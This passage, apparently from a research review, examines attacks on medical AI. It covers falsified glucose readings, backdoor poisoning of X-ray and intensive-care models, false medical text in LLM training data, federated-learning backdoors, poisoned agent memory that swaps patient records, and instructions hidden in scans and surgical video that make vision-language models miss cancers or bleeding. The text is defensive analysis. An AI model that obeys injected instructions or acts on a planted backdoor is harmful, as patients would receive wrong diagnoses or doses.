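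These limits required every altered reading to be high, so a true value of 70 had to rise by at least 55, whereas in the image experiments an altered scan had to stay close to the original. A crude forecast that repeated the latest altered reading would have been wrong every time. The LSTM was fairly robust by comparison, and the experiment provides little evidence of any weakness specific to machine learning.

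The percentages also count a forecast barely over the line the same as one far above it. For the patient in the earlier example, the difference is large:

| False forecast | Extra insulin | Glucose afterwards, starting from 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 126 mg/dL | 0.32 units | about 74 |
| 160 mg/dL | 1 unit | about 40 |
| 181 mg/dL | 1.42 units | about 19 |

The third error could be fatal, though the first would probably do no harm. Elnawawy and colleagues inferred the risk of a fatal overdose from the forecasts, without calculating doses or simulating their effects.

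The connection to authorised products is indirect too. The researchers reviewed 20 of the 521 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 2022, and found published attacks on the types of model that three diabetes products appeared to use. One of these, d-Nav, uses an LSTM. But they identified no known flaw in a compatible sensor for any of the three. They pointed instead to general weaknesses in Bluetooth and internet connections. (Radio links between diabetes devices can use authentication and encryption, but *Automating insulin delivery through pump and continuous glucose monitoring connectivity* notes that both are optional.)

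Venugopalan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no automated insulin delivery system yet used a deep neural network, so the attack was then more relevant to apps that recommend doses. Forecasting methods have since changed, and many of those cited in *GlucoAgent* (2026) are large pretrained models or language models. Results from a small 2020 network may not apply to them.

### False readings from a real sensor

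The 2024 experiment altered numbers in a dataset, whereas Bird, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies*, attacked a commercial continuous glucose monitor (CGM) on a laboratory bench. Two pumps mixed a solution to match a simulated patient's blood glucose minute by minute, and the sensor measured it. OpenAPS, an open-source program, used the readings to calculate insulin doses, and the simulator calculated how the patient's glucose would respond.

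During the attack, a phone app replaced the glucose sensor's readings with higher ones. Sensors normally shut down when their readings look faulty, but this one kept working, and OpenAPS recommended more insulin than it had without the attack. The researchers ran the attack three times and reported the flaw to the manufacturer. The insulin pump and the patient were simulated, and the paper does not state how far the patient's glucose fell.

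OpenAPS calculates doses with fixed equations, so the attack did not need to fool a learned model. An attacker who controls the pump directly does not need to fool one either. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Prognosis for Medical Device Security* describes how, more than a decade ago, the researcher Barnaby Jack made an insulin pump release its entire contents from 300 feet away.

The attack raised the sensor's average error from 3.6% to 18.8%. Bird and colleagues cite 20% as the limit for acceptable clinical performance, so a check based only on average error would have passed the attacked sensor.

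Accidental sensor faults show that false readings can hurt people outside the laboratory. FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* covers sensors that read too low, which can lead patients to skip insulin or eat too much sugar. By 7 January 2026, the manufacturer had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault. Epocrates' *FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors recalled due to risk of incorrect high glucose* (2024) describes an earlier recall in which readings were too high, as in these attacks, and lists two injuries and no deaths. The totals do not show which error is more dangerous, because they also depend on how many people wore faulty sensors and for how long.

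Requiring patients to approve each dose may offer little protection, since they see the same false number that the app uses. These sensors are meant to replace finger-prick tests for most treatment decisions. The FDA advises patients to use a blood glucose meter when a reading does not match their symptoms or expectations. This check could expose an attack if patients noticed the mismatch in time. None of these experiments tested whether patients would refuse a dangerous dose.

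### Training a detector on the patients who are hardest to fool

Another defence is to screen readings before the model uses them. Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from the Good Ones*, propose training the detector only on patients whose forecasts are hard to manipulate. They ran the 2024 attack on 12 OhioT1DM patients and gave each moment a risk score:

R = S · (y − f)²

Here y is the forecast from genuine readings, f is the forecast under attack, and S is a weight for the type of error. Mistaking low glucose for high has a weight of 64, mistaking normal for high has 32, and the other errors have smaller weights. A forecast that moves from 90 to 160 therefore scores 32 × 70² = 156,800. The researchers had no access to specialists and chose the weights themselves.

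Each patient's scores over time form a risk profile. The researchers used a program to cluster similar profiles, and based on the clusters they labeled three patients less vulnerable and nine more vulnerable. They then trained three kinds of detector on data from the three less vulnerable patients and compared them with detectors trained on all 12. Recall is the share of altered readings a detector catches, and precision falls when it raises false alarms.

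| Detector | Change in recall | Change in precision |
|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours, which compares a reading with similar past ones | +27.5% | −5% |
| One-class SVM, which draws a boundary around normal data | +16.8% | +7.5% |
| MAD-GAN, a neural network that learns normal sequences | None | Little or none |

The improvements are relative, so a 27.5% increase would raise a recall of 0.60 to about 0.77. MAD-GAN flagged every altered reading regardless of which patients it was trained on. A detector that flagged every reading would do the same, so MAD-GAN's precision matters too, but the paper shows it only in a chart.

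The less vulnerable patients tended to have more normal readings, which Elnawawy and colleagues argue gives the detector a clearer picture of genuine data. But because all the altered readings were high, a detector trained on people who seldom have high glucose may do well simply by flagging high readings. It would then raise more false alarms for patients whose glucose is often high, who need insulin most. Separate precision figures for each patient would show whether this happened.

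The 2025 study also puts patient 3 in the more vulnerable group, which looks odd. In the 2024 tests, this patient was the hardest to push from low to high, the most heavily weighted error. The 2025 study seems to use the same patient numbering.

The study treats false alarms as less serious than missed attacks. That is reasonable for a short interruption in insulin delivery, because an overdose can kill faster than a lack of insulin, but repeated interruptions could still do harm. FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care Issues Voluntary Medical Device Correction* reports 700 adverse events and 59 injuries after a pump fault stopped insulin delivery.

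The researchers tested only one attack, which was not designed to evade the detectors. An attacker who raised the readings gradually might be harder to detect. *ROAST* (2026) also proposes risk-aware selective training for detectors.

### Limiting what the forecasting model can do

Venugopalan and colleagues designed GlucOS, a system that limits how much insulin a faulty or malicious forecasting model can make the pump deliver. It runs the model alongside a simpler program, the "reactive safe model", which calculates insulin only from current glucose and the insulin still active in the body. The design assumes that all correct methods deliver the same total insulin over a long enough period and that a good forecast changes only the timing, because the body's need depends on food and its own glucose production.

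GlucOS adds up how much more insulin the forecasting model has delivered over the past three hours than the safe model would have. It caps the difference at three hours' worth of background insulin, the amount a person needs even without eating. If the forecast is wrong, the body's glucose production should gradually offset the excess.

The researchers tested the cap on 21 simulated patients, using a malicious model that output ten times the proper dose. The table shows how much time the patients spent with blood glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

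| Control method | Time in range |
|---|---|
| Safe model alone | 82.5% |
| Forecasting model, no cap | 88.4% |
| Forecasting model, with cap | 86.8% |
| Tenfold overdose, no cap | 0% |
| Tenfold overdose, with cap | 78.2% |

Without the cap, all the simulated patients had low glucose all the time, which would have killed real people. With it, their average time in the target glucose range stayed above the recommended 70%, and the cap did little harm to the performance of a model that was working properly. However, the team also aimed to keep time below 70 mg/dL under 4%, and the paper does not report how much time patients spent below that level during the capped attack.

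Patients could still be harmed even with the cap. If a person needs 0.8 units of background insulin an hour (an invented but plausible figure), the forecasting model could deliver an extra 2.4 units. That is more than twice the dose that lowered the patient's glucose from 90 to 40 in the earlier example. Slow absorption and the body's glucose production would lessen the drop, but Venugopalan and colleagues acknowledge that glucose could still go too low.

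GlucOS also assumes that sensor readings are accurate, so it would not reliably stop the attacks on CGM readings. If the true value is 90 and the sensor reads 160, the safe model will also increase the insulin dose, and the forecasting model can add its allowance on top. Another check stops the pump when glucose falls much faster than the insulin should lower it, but a false high reading could hide that fall until the attack ended, when the insulin would already be in the body.

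The cap does help when the readings are true but the forecast is wrong. In one scenario, someone serves the patient a meal with a calculated amount of carbohydrate, which produces genuine readings that lead to a wrong forecast.

The researchers tested a separate protection on a real pump attached to a stuffed animal. It caught every command that an altered pump driver had added, dropped or changed. One person has used the full system to control insulin. Six students used only its early warnings of low glucose for two months, and their average time below 70 mg/dL fell from 2.7% to 1.6%. There was no control group, and none of the seven people faced an attack.

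### Which lessons apply to other treatments?

Intensive-care teams also make repeated dosing decisions. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) builds on work by Komorowski and colleagues, who used patient records to train a system that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for sepsis patients every four hours. A falsely low blood pressure reading could lead such a system to recommend too much of either, much as a falsely high glucose reading leads to too much insulin. A backup program that used the same false reading would probably make the same mistake.

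The GlucOS cap would be harder to apply to sepsis. It depends on all correct methods delivering the same total dose, and there is no equally simple rule for sepsis, where clinicians adapt treatment to each patient. A limit on how quickly the dose may change would suit vasopressors better, since *ICU-Sepsis* (2024) notes that abrupt changes can cause high blood pressure or a disturbed heart rhythm.

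Some treatments are also harder to reverse than others. Vasopressors given through a drip usually wear off within minutes, so staff who spot an error can lower the dose and see the effect quickly, although a short surge may already have done damage. Excess fluid is more like insulin because it takes much longer to leave the body. Stopping treatment can also be unsafe. A diabetes pump can usually be paused for a while, but a patient whose blood pressure depends on a vasopressor may collapse if the drip stops.

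A system that recalculates every five minutes can correct a single false reading quickly, while one that decides every four hours may act on it for much longer unless a clinician steps in. Liu cites earlier research in which small changes at critical moments led automated systems to make poor sequences of decisions.

Attackers can also cause harm by preventing treatment. *DSTAN-Med* (2026) considers false data from bedside monitors that keeps readings below the alarm threshold during a real emergency, or sets off so many false alarms that staff stop trusting the alarms. In the first case, the delay endangers the patient even if the effects of every drug given later are easy to reverse.

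## How can tampering with training data or stored memory cause errors much later?

The attacks on glucose sensors work only while someone keeps falsifying the readings. Data poisoning leaves a fault in the model, so errors can appear months after the attacker has finished, in patients who were still healthy at the time of the tampering. Some AI systems also store past requests and retrieve them later, and a false entry can cause similarly delayed errors.

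### How a backdoor forms

Suppose that a hospital employee adds a small mark to the corner of 250 X-rays that show pneumonia, changes their labels to "healthy" and submits them to a collection of training images. The developer, who suspects nothing, trains a model on the whole collection. In a simplified model, the score for pneumonia is

s = a + v · m

Here a is the part of the score that depends on the lungs, m is 1 if the image has the mark and 0 if it does not, and v is the weight that training gives to the mark. The probability is again p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). For an image with label y (1 for pneumonia, 0 for healthy), the gradient that training uses to adjust v is

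∂L/∂v = (p − y) · m

The marked images show pneumonia but are labeled "healthy", so p is too high and training on each of them lowers v. Images without the mark have m = 0 and don't change v. Suppose v ends up at −6.

The developer then tests the model on new X-rays. None of them has the mark, so v doesn't affect the predictions and the accuracy looks normal. A year later, the attacker adds the mark to the X-ray of a patient whose lungs give a score of 3, and the model's predicted probability of pneumonia falls from 95% to 5%.

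A real network has no separate parameter for the mark, so training on clean images can disturb the backdoor somewhat. But the toy model shows why ordinary validation misses it. The attacker usually needs access to the training data and later to the patient's scan. A trigger that occurs naturally, such as text that one clinic's scanner prints on every image, would make access to the scan unnecessary.

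### Poisoned intensive-care records

A trigger is harder to hide in a patient's record than in an image. Blood pressure can change from hour to hour but height cannot, and many entries are blank. In *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks*, Joe, Mehra and colleagues (2021) designed a trigger to fit these patterns. They used 21,139 intensive-care records from MIMIC-III, each with 17 measurements over 48 hours. For each measurement, they calculated how its values at different hours normally vary together, then drew a random series of 48 changes with the same pattern. They left the blank entries, about 57% of the total, unchanged.

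They measured the strength of the trigger with the Mahalanobis distance:

d = √(tᵀ C⁻¹ t)

Here t is the list of 48 changes to one measurement, and C is a table of how much the measurement varies at each hour and how closely its values at different hours move together. Changes that zigzag unnaturally increase d much more than changes that follow the measurement's usual pattern. The strongest trigger had a distance of 2 for each measurement. If a measurement followed a normal distribution, a typical patient's values would be at a distance of about 6.9 from the average, so the trigger is well within ordinary variation.

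The researchers added the trigger to the records of some patients who had survived and changtheir recorded outcome to death. They then trained three types of model to predict death in hospital: logistic regression, a simple neural network and an LSTM. With less than 5% of the records poisoned, adding the trigger to new patients' records made the models falsely predict death 97% of the time on average. The models' AUC on unaltered records hardly changed. The reverse attack, which makes the models predict survival for dying patients, worked about as well.

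The LSTM was the hardest to poison. Joe and colleagues suspect this is because it relies mostly on the last few hours of data, as Sun and colleagues had found, so much of the trigger has little effect.

This was an early demonstration on a research dataset. A hospital could have caught the attack by comparing recorded outcomes with discharge letters or a death register, a check the researchers did not test. Five per cent of the records is about 1,000 patients, and the comparison would show survivors among them listed as dead. The attacker would also have to alter a later patient's measurements to trigger the backdoor, although this requires no knowledge of the model.

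### Are a few hundred samples enough?

From 41 security studies, Abtahi and colleagues conclude that only 100 to 500 poisoned samples can be enough for an attack, typically with a success rate of at least 60%, and that the number needed stays about the same however large the training set is. If so, collecting more data would not protect a hospital. One employee could add 250 images to a million over weeks or months, and they would make up only 0.025% of the total.

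The table gives the experimental results that the paper relies on.

| Type of model | Poisoned samples | Success rate | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained to follow instructions | 250–500 | 60–80% | Standard language datasets |
| Language model trained on human ratings | 100–250 | 60–75% | Artificial ratings |
| Convolutional image network | 100–500 | 70–95% | General image collections and some medical ones |
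| Vision transformer | 200–400 | 65–85% | General image collections |
| Language model trained jointly by several institutions | 250 | At least 60% | Simulated institutions |
| Agent that learns by trial and error | 150–300 | 65–80% | Simulated tasks |

The paper lists medical data only for the convolutional networks. It assigns a clinical use to every row, such as "clinical documentation and diagnosis" for the first, but most of these uses are extrapolated from tests on non-medical material. Some of the citations also fit poorly with the models they are listed for. The study cited for vision transformers dates from 2018, two years before that design appeared. The one cited for convolutional networks is best known for backdoors in models that read handwritten digits and street signs.

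The researchers are more cautious about their attack scenarios, which apply these results to hospitals. They rate their confidence as medium for five of the eight scenarios, meaning that studies in related fields support them, and low for the other three. They rate none as high, which would require direct support from health care studies.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that the absolute number of poisoned documents matters, although the study used no medical data. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models received more training text, as is usual, but the number of poisoned documents was fixed at 100, 250 or 500 regardless of model size. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

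With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents. The researchers also tried poisoning the data that developers use later to adapt a finished model to a task. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

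These simple backdoors made a model write gibberish, switch to German or comply with requests it should refuse. The AI company Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the experiments, claims the finding about training from scratch only for simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. The experiments do not show whether teaching a model to miss one kind of tumour would take more examples or fewer.

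In the toy model, only images with the mark change v, so adding a million images without it makes no difference. This may explain why the number of poisoned images can matter more than their percentage. The same reasoning casts doubt on one of Abtahi and colleagues' main examples, in which about 250 poisoned images among a million make a model miss early lung cancers in particular demographic groups. Belonging to such a group is not a rare trigger. If the collection also held 2,000 correctly labelled cancers from that group (an invented figure), those images would push the model back towards the right answer. The share of false labels within the group would then matter, and 250 might be too few.

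### False medical claims in training text

An attacker can also poison a language model without a trigger, by putting false statements where developers collect training text. Alber, Yang and colleagues tested this in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) by planting medical misinformation in The Pile, a large public collection of text. Even a small amount of misinformation could produce harmful models, according to a March 2025 summary by AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety.

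Poisoning that plants a false claim about a topic could reach more patients than a backdoor, because anyone who asks about that topic may get the claim. It should also be easier to find, since a tester doesn't have to guess a secret phrase, though there are many medical topics to test.

The study's supplementary information lists how often medical terms occur in The Pile. Depression, strokes and blood pressure are among the most common, while the names of particular medicines are among the rarest. The training data would contain fewer accurate pages about a rarely mentioned medicine, so an attacker might need less text to make a model learn false claims about it. Most of the medical terms come from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, where planting a false claim would usually be harder than on an open website.

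Hospitals that adapt a public model to their own notes also risk starting with one that someone has already altered. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* describes a demonstration called PoisonGPT, whose creators edited an open model's parameters so that it would spread misinformation. They then uploaded it to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to show how easily others might use it without knowing it had been altered.

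### Why privacy law can get in the way

Poisoned records may look suspicious only as a group. In one of Abtahi and colleagues' scenarios, an attacker pays 200 to 500 people to visit a health system's clinics over 12 to 18 months and describe scripted symptoms. Recruiting these people would cost an estimated $20,000 to $200,000. AI scribes record the symptoms, and the health system later trains other models on the notes. Each visit is real and each bill is accurate, so checking records individually would find nothing wrong.

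Investigators would have to compare many patients' visits, possibly at several hospitals, to uncover the plan. Abtahi and colleagues argue that the US health privacy law HIPAA and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) make this difficult. Hospitals need a legal basis for analysing identifiable records, and many avoid large searches for unusual patterns because they fear breaking the rules. Investigators may also be unable to justify a search without the evidence it would produce.

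The paper acknowledges that both laws allow hospitals to process data for their own operations and for legitimate security purposes. It describes the obstacles as practical hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers. It gives no example of an investigation that privacy law prevented, so it shows why the law could slow detection but not how often this happens.

### One hospital in a shared model

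Federated learning lets hospitals train a model together without exchanging patient data. A central server sends the current model to every hospital. Each hospital trains it on its own patients and returns the new parameters, and the server averages them:

θ_new = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · θₖ

Here θₖ is the set of parameters from hospital k, nₖ is the number of training examples at that hospital, and n is the total across all hospitals. The server then sends the averaged model back to every hospital, and the cycle repeats.

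If five hospitals have equal amounts of data, averaging reduces any one hospital's change to a fifth of its size. A malicious hospital can repeat the change in every round. It can also multiply the change by five before sending it, which cancels the reduction unless the server limits the size of updates. The other hospitals cannot inspect its images because the system is designed to keep them private.

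*Secure yet fragile* (Fime, Samiha and colleagues, 2026) tested backdoors in a simulation with five hospitals. It trained only the final layer of CLIP, a model that links images to text, to classify small medical images. It compared the standard method, FedAvg, with three variants. FedProx discourages each hospital's model from moving far from the shared model, FedBN keeps some layers local to adjust for each hospital's data, and FedPer keeps the final layer local. The table shows some results from the weakest of three attack settings.

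| Method and images | Accuracy without poisoning | Accuracy after poisoning | Attack success when the trigger is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, bowel tissue | 84.7% | 18.7% | 99.9% |
| FedAvg, kidney cells | 59.0% | 32.1% | 100% |
| FedProx, bowel tissue | 75.5% | 76.0% | 50.7% |
| FedProx, kidney cells | 46.0% | 45.0% | 99.8% |
| FedBN, kidney cells | 41.7% | 41.2% | 99.6% |
| FedPer, bowel tissue | 75.8% | 82.2% | 9.4% |

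The FedAvg results are poor evidence of a backdoor, although they look the most alarming. Accuracy on ordinary images collapsed, which any routine test would reveal. The figures would also fit a model that gives almost every image the same label. If that label were the attacker's, the success rate would be close to 100% with or without the trigger.

The FedProx result on bowel tissue is more convincing because the model stayed as accurate as before on ordinary images, while the attack succeeded on about half of the images with the trigger. The kidney-cell models also kept their accuracy under FedProx and FedBN, but they were wrong more than half the time even before the attack. The paper does not report how often the poisoned models chose the attacker's label without the trigger, which would show how much the trigger contributed. It also does not state how many of the five hospitals were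 malicious.

Most of Fime and colleagues' other results come from evasion attacks. For example, a weak PGD attack reduced FedAvg's accuracy on bowel tissue from 84.7% to 37.8%. These results show that a jointly trained model can be as vulnerable as any other, but they don't show whether one hospital can damage a model the others use.

Florida Atlantic University's announcement, *Secure Yet Fragile* (Nussbaum, August 2026), conflates the two findings. It warns that an attack on one participant could affect all the others, but supports this with the effect of small changes to medical images. Only the backdoor experiment is relevant to the warning, and its clearest result is the roughly 50% success rate with FedProx.

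### False entries in an agent's memory

Some hospitals may soon use AI agents that answer staff questions by searching patient records. Such an agent can store past questions with their solutions, then use the most similar ones as examples when it answers a new question. If all the staff share this memory, a false entry created by one user can affect the answers that others receive later. By contrast, an instruction hidden in a document can affect an answer only if the agent reads it while working on that question.

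In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested an attack by someone who can only ask an LLM agent questions. The questions include a false claim that one patient's data is now stored under another patient's number. If the agent saves this claim and retrieves it later when a colleague asks about the first patient, it may return the second patient's data.

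The result depended heavily on what was already in the memory. The table shows how often the agent used the wrong patient's data.

| Memory before the attack | Past entries retrieved per question | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six legitimate entries | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| Six legitimate entries | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six legitimate entries | 10 | 38% | 27% |

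Two of the six legitimate entries were correct answers to other questions about the targeted patient. For GPT-4o-mini, these entries mostly kept the false ones from being retrieved. Llama still received the false entries almost every time but followed the correct ones. Retrieving more entries weakened the protection because it added more false entries as well as correct ones. Increasing the attacker's attempts from two to four made little difference.

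Sunil and colleagues infer that the attack would be much harder in a real hospital, where the memory might hold millions of entries. But the agent retrieves entries by how closely their wording matches the new question, so legitimate entries about other patients may offer little protection, and a newly admitted patient would have few or no entries of their own. The experiment also used only one pair of patients and one final question, with small models from 2024, so the percentages may not apply to current agents.

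The researchers then tested a defence in which a model gives each proposed entry a trust score from 0 to 1, and the agent stores only those with high scores. With GPT-4o-mini, the defence rejected all 23 proposed entries, which kept out malicious ones but left the memory empty and therefore useless. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 entries, all with perfect scores, although 54 of them were malicious.

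In each test, the same model ran the agent and checked its entries, so wording that misled the agent was likely to pass the check too. The defence could also compare answers with the dataset's correct answers, which a hospital would not have.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a broader study of agents outside medicine, found a similar trade-off between usefulness and safety. Attacks succeeded about half the time on average, and more often against agents that stored and retrieved memories more readily. Existing defences against prompt injection missed many of the attacks, because a false statement of fact may not look like an instruction. The study did not cover memory shared between users.

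### How long could the tampering last?

Deleting poisoned records does not repair a model that has already learned from them. The developer also has to retrain the model from a clean starting point, and if any poisoned records remain in the archive, retraining may restore the backdoor. Abtahi and colleagues describe a cycle in which an AI scribe learns from notes it wrote itself. In that case, deleting the original false visits would not remove their influence from later notes.

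Further training on clean data may weaken a backdoor without removing it. When Souly and colleagues continued training some of their poisoned models on clean text, the backdoor that switched the language to German slowly faded. How fast it faded depended on how they had planted it. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so early fading did not reliably predict later strength. They did not test whether backdoors would survive the full safety training that commercial models receive, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive.

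In federated learning, expelling a malicious hospital stops new poisoned updates but leaves the effects of the old ones in the shared parameters. The surest remedy is to return to a version of the model saved before the attack and continue training without that hospital. Fime and colleagues saved their model after every round, which would make this possible, but a real consortium would also have to know when the attack began. If discovery took more than a year, as Abtahi and colleagues guess, the consortium could lose a year of legitimate training.

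Planted misinformation can outlast any single model because developers reuse the same collections of text. Correcting the original web page does not change copies developers have already downloaded.

An agent's memory is easier to repair than a trained model because its entries are separate pieces of text that staff can read and delete. But retraining or replacing the model does not change the memory, so the new model may rely on the same false entry. An audit could search for entries that redirect one patient's number to another, but subtler false entries would be harder to find. Dash and colleagues note that current agents have no robust way to track where an entry came from. Staff would also have to correct any notes or prescriptions based on the false entry, since deleting it from the agent's memory does not change the patient's record.

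## How can models that read scans and write reports be misled?

The image classifiers in earlier sections return a label or a probability. A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in sentences, so a hospital can ask it to describe a CT scan or draft a whole report. An image encoder turns the scan into lists of numbers, which enter the language model alongside the words of the request. The model then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of an answer y, given the image I and the request x, is

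P(y | I, x) = P(y₁ | I, x) · P(y₂ | I, x, y₁) · P(y₃ | I, x, y₁, y₂) · …

This formula does not separate instructions from evidence, so the model may treat words in a scan or an attached document as part of the request. The radiologist Tugba Akinci D'Antonoli explained at the 2026 European Congress of Radiology that instructions and data are hard to tell apart because both are ordinary language, according to Behrends in *Poisoned pixels, phishing, prompt injection*. As a result, people who cannot program can carry out attacks. Another speaker, Brendan Kelly, warned about PDFs and the headers of scan files, which hold text such as the patient's name and the type of exam.

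A wrong answer can sound convincing because, in the formula, each token depends on the ones before it. If the first sentence of a report describes the liver as healthy, the rest will probably describe a smooth, normal liver.

### Instructions written into medical images

*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer, three each of CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photographs and tissue slides. The researchers added an instruction telling the model to name the organ but call it healthy. They put it in the typed request, in the image itself, or in another image that the model saw just before. A licensed physician checked whether each answer missed the cancer. Answers counted as harmless if the model refused to give false information or disclosed that it had left out the disease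 as instructed.

| Model version | Cancers missed without the instruction | Cancers missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core (May 2024) | 41% | 92% |

The models were already poor at reading scans, naming the right organ only 59% to 80% of the time. Every image contained a cancer, so the test could not measure how often the models would report a tumour that was not there, or whether an instruction could make them do so. The typed version is also a weak example of deception, because nothing indicated to the model that the user did not want what the request asked for.

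The instructions inside the images are more worrying because a person could easily overlook some of them. The faintest were dark grey letters on a nearly black background, 17 grey levels apart on a scale of 256. They worked about as well as bold text on GPT-4o and Reka Core. Claude 3 Opus probably did not read the faint text, since its miss rate was 14%, compared with 69% for bold text, and was lower than its rate without any attack. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still missed 33% with faint text.

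An instruction in the preceding image caused fewer errors overall, but it matters for models that compare scans over time. If a system sends a patient's prior exam along with the current one, text in the archived scan could influence the new report. Clusmann and colleagues did not test real pairs of exams.

One study tested whether a second copy of the same model could supervise the first. The second copy received the image and the first answer, and was told to look for malicious content and either repeat the answer or give a better one. This failed for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Reka Core, presumably because the supervisor read the same hidden instruction. A sentence reminding the model to follow high ethical standards did not help these three either, but it cut the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%.

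Text in an image can mislead these models even when nobody is attacking them. *AI in medicine*, from heise online, describes a study of Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o in which extra text on tissue slides acted as an unintended prompt. Handwritten labels and watermarks are common on such slides.

### False text in surgical video

An attacker has hundreds of chances to place the text in a video, compared with one in a single image. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) added false statements to 100 clips from operations and endoscopies. The models had eight tasks, such as spotting bleeding, finding polyps and judging a surgeon's skill. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

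| Model | No attack | Brief text, early | Brief text, late | Text throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 71% | 73% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 61% | 57% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 39% | 59% | 16% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 44% | 39% | 24% |

Every model did worse when the text was shown for longer. Qwen 2.5-VL lost much more accuracy from text shown early than from text shown late, perhaps because it gives more weight to the first frames. Text that imitated the equipment's own display was usually less effective than an obvious overlay, but o4-mini-high did equally badly with both.

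In another test, on ten clips with bleeding, the researchers asked each model to assess the blood's colour, flow, source and quantity before giving a verdict. Under attack, the models got many of these steps wrong too. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the false text disrupts perception and does not merely override the final decision. The written steps don't prove this, because a model may generate steps that fit the false answer. Either way, a surgeon who asked for the reasoning would often have read a consistent account of an operation without bleeding.

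Spelling out the steps did not reliably protect the models. It raised Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy under attack from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%. The test used only ten clips, so either change could be due to chance.

Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted better than its predecessor and sometimes warned about the added text, but newer models still fail some tests. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a Korean study of typed prompt injection in medical advice found that more than 94% of the tested interactions produced unsafe responses, and that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also failed. Researchers have since tested Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on skin images with one-word false labels. The strongest models available in December 2026 are newer still, so percentages from 2024 are a poor guide to their behavior.

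### Drawing attention to the background

An attacker can also mislead a vision-language model with a perturbation that contains no readable words. *When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedFocusLeak, which alters the background and leaves the diseased area unchanged.

The attack begins by having GPT-4 write a plausible but false finding for the scan. The program turns this finding into a target picture. Another model, MedSAM, outlines the area that matters for the diagnosis, and the program picks the ten largest square patches outside it. It then changes the pixels in those patches, by up to 16 grey levels, to make two things happen in a set of surrogate models. The features of the altered scan should resemble those of the target picture, and the surrogate's attention should move to the background. Attention here means the weights that decide how much each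 part of the image contributes to the answer. The program minimises

L = L_match + λ · (log A_lesion − log A_background)

L_match falls as the features become more alike. A_lesion and A_background are the total attention on each region, and λ sets the weight given to attention. If 80% of the attention is on the lesion and 20% on the background, the part in brackets is log 4, or about 1.39. If the shares are reversed, it is about −1.39.

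The researchers transferred the altered images to six other models. GPT-4 compared each model's findings on the altered and unaltered images and scored the change from 0 to 1. Plausible changes to the diagnosis raised the score, while obvious blunders, such as describing an X-ray as an MRI scan, lowered it. The average score was 0.79 for InternVL 8B, 0.75 for Qwen2.5-VL 7B and 0.68 for BioMedLlama-Vision, but only 0.39 for MedVLM-R1 and a little under 0.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 scored between 0.45 and 0.51, depending on the type of image. Removing the attention term from the attack lowered the score for Gemini 2.5 Pro from 0.46 to 0.27, so the term seems to matter.

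The judge compared each answer with the model's own earlier answer instead of the true diagnosis, so a score of 0.5 does not mean that half the diagnoses were wrong. An attack that corrected a mistake could count as a success. The ultrasound figures for GPT-5 and BioMedLlama-Vision are also labelled "predicted", so they may not be measurements.

Human ratings are better evidence of clinical error. Three medical interns, supervised by a senior expert, compared answers before and after the attack for 30 cases of each imaging type. They rated the harm at 3.94 on a five-point scale, where 3 means mildly misleading and 5 means likely to cause a serious diagnostic error. In one example, a model that had reported a possible brain tumour described the scan as normal after the attack.

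The same interns rated image quality at 3.5, on a scale where 3 means the changes are noticeable and 5 means the two images look identical, which undermines the paper's description of the perturbations as imperceptible. Smaller changes worked less well. With a limit of 4 grey levels, the score for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.33.

### When a changed report is a dangerous one

Automatic scoring of reports is difficult because wording and meaning can change separately. Take the sentence "There is a suspicious nodule in the right upper lobe." Replacing "a" with "no" keeps nine of the ten words and reverses the finding, while a radiologist could describe the same nodule in almost entirely different words. *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), which presents a model for chest CT scans, therefore gives little weight to measures of word overlap. It relies more on a program that checks each report for 18 abnormalities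 and compares the result with reference labels. For each abnormality,

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

and the overall score is the average of the 18 values. Another measure, GREEN, uses a trained model to look for clinically relevant errors.

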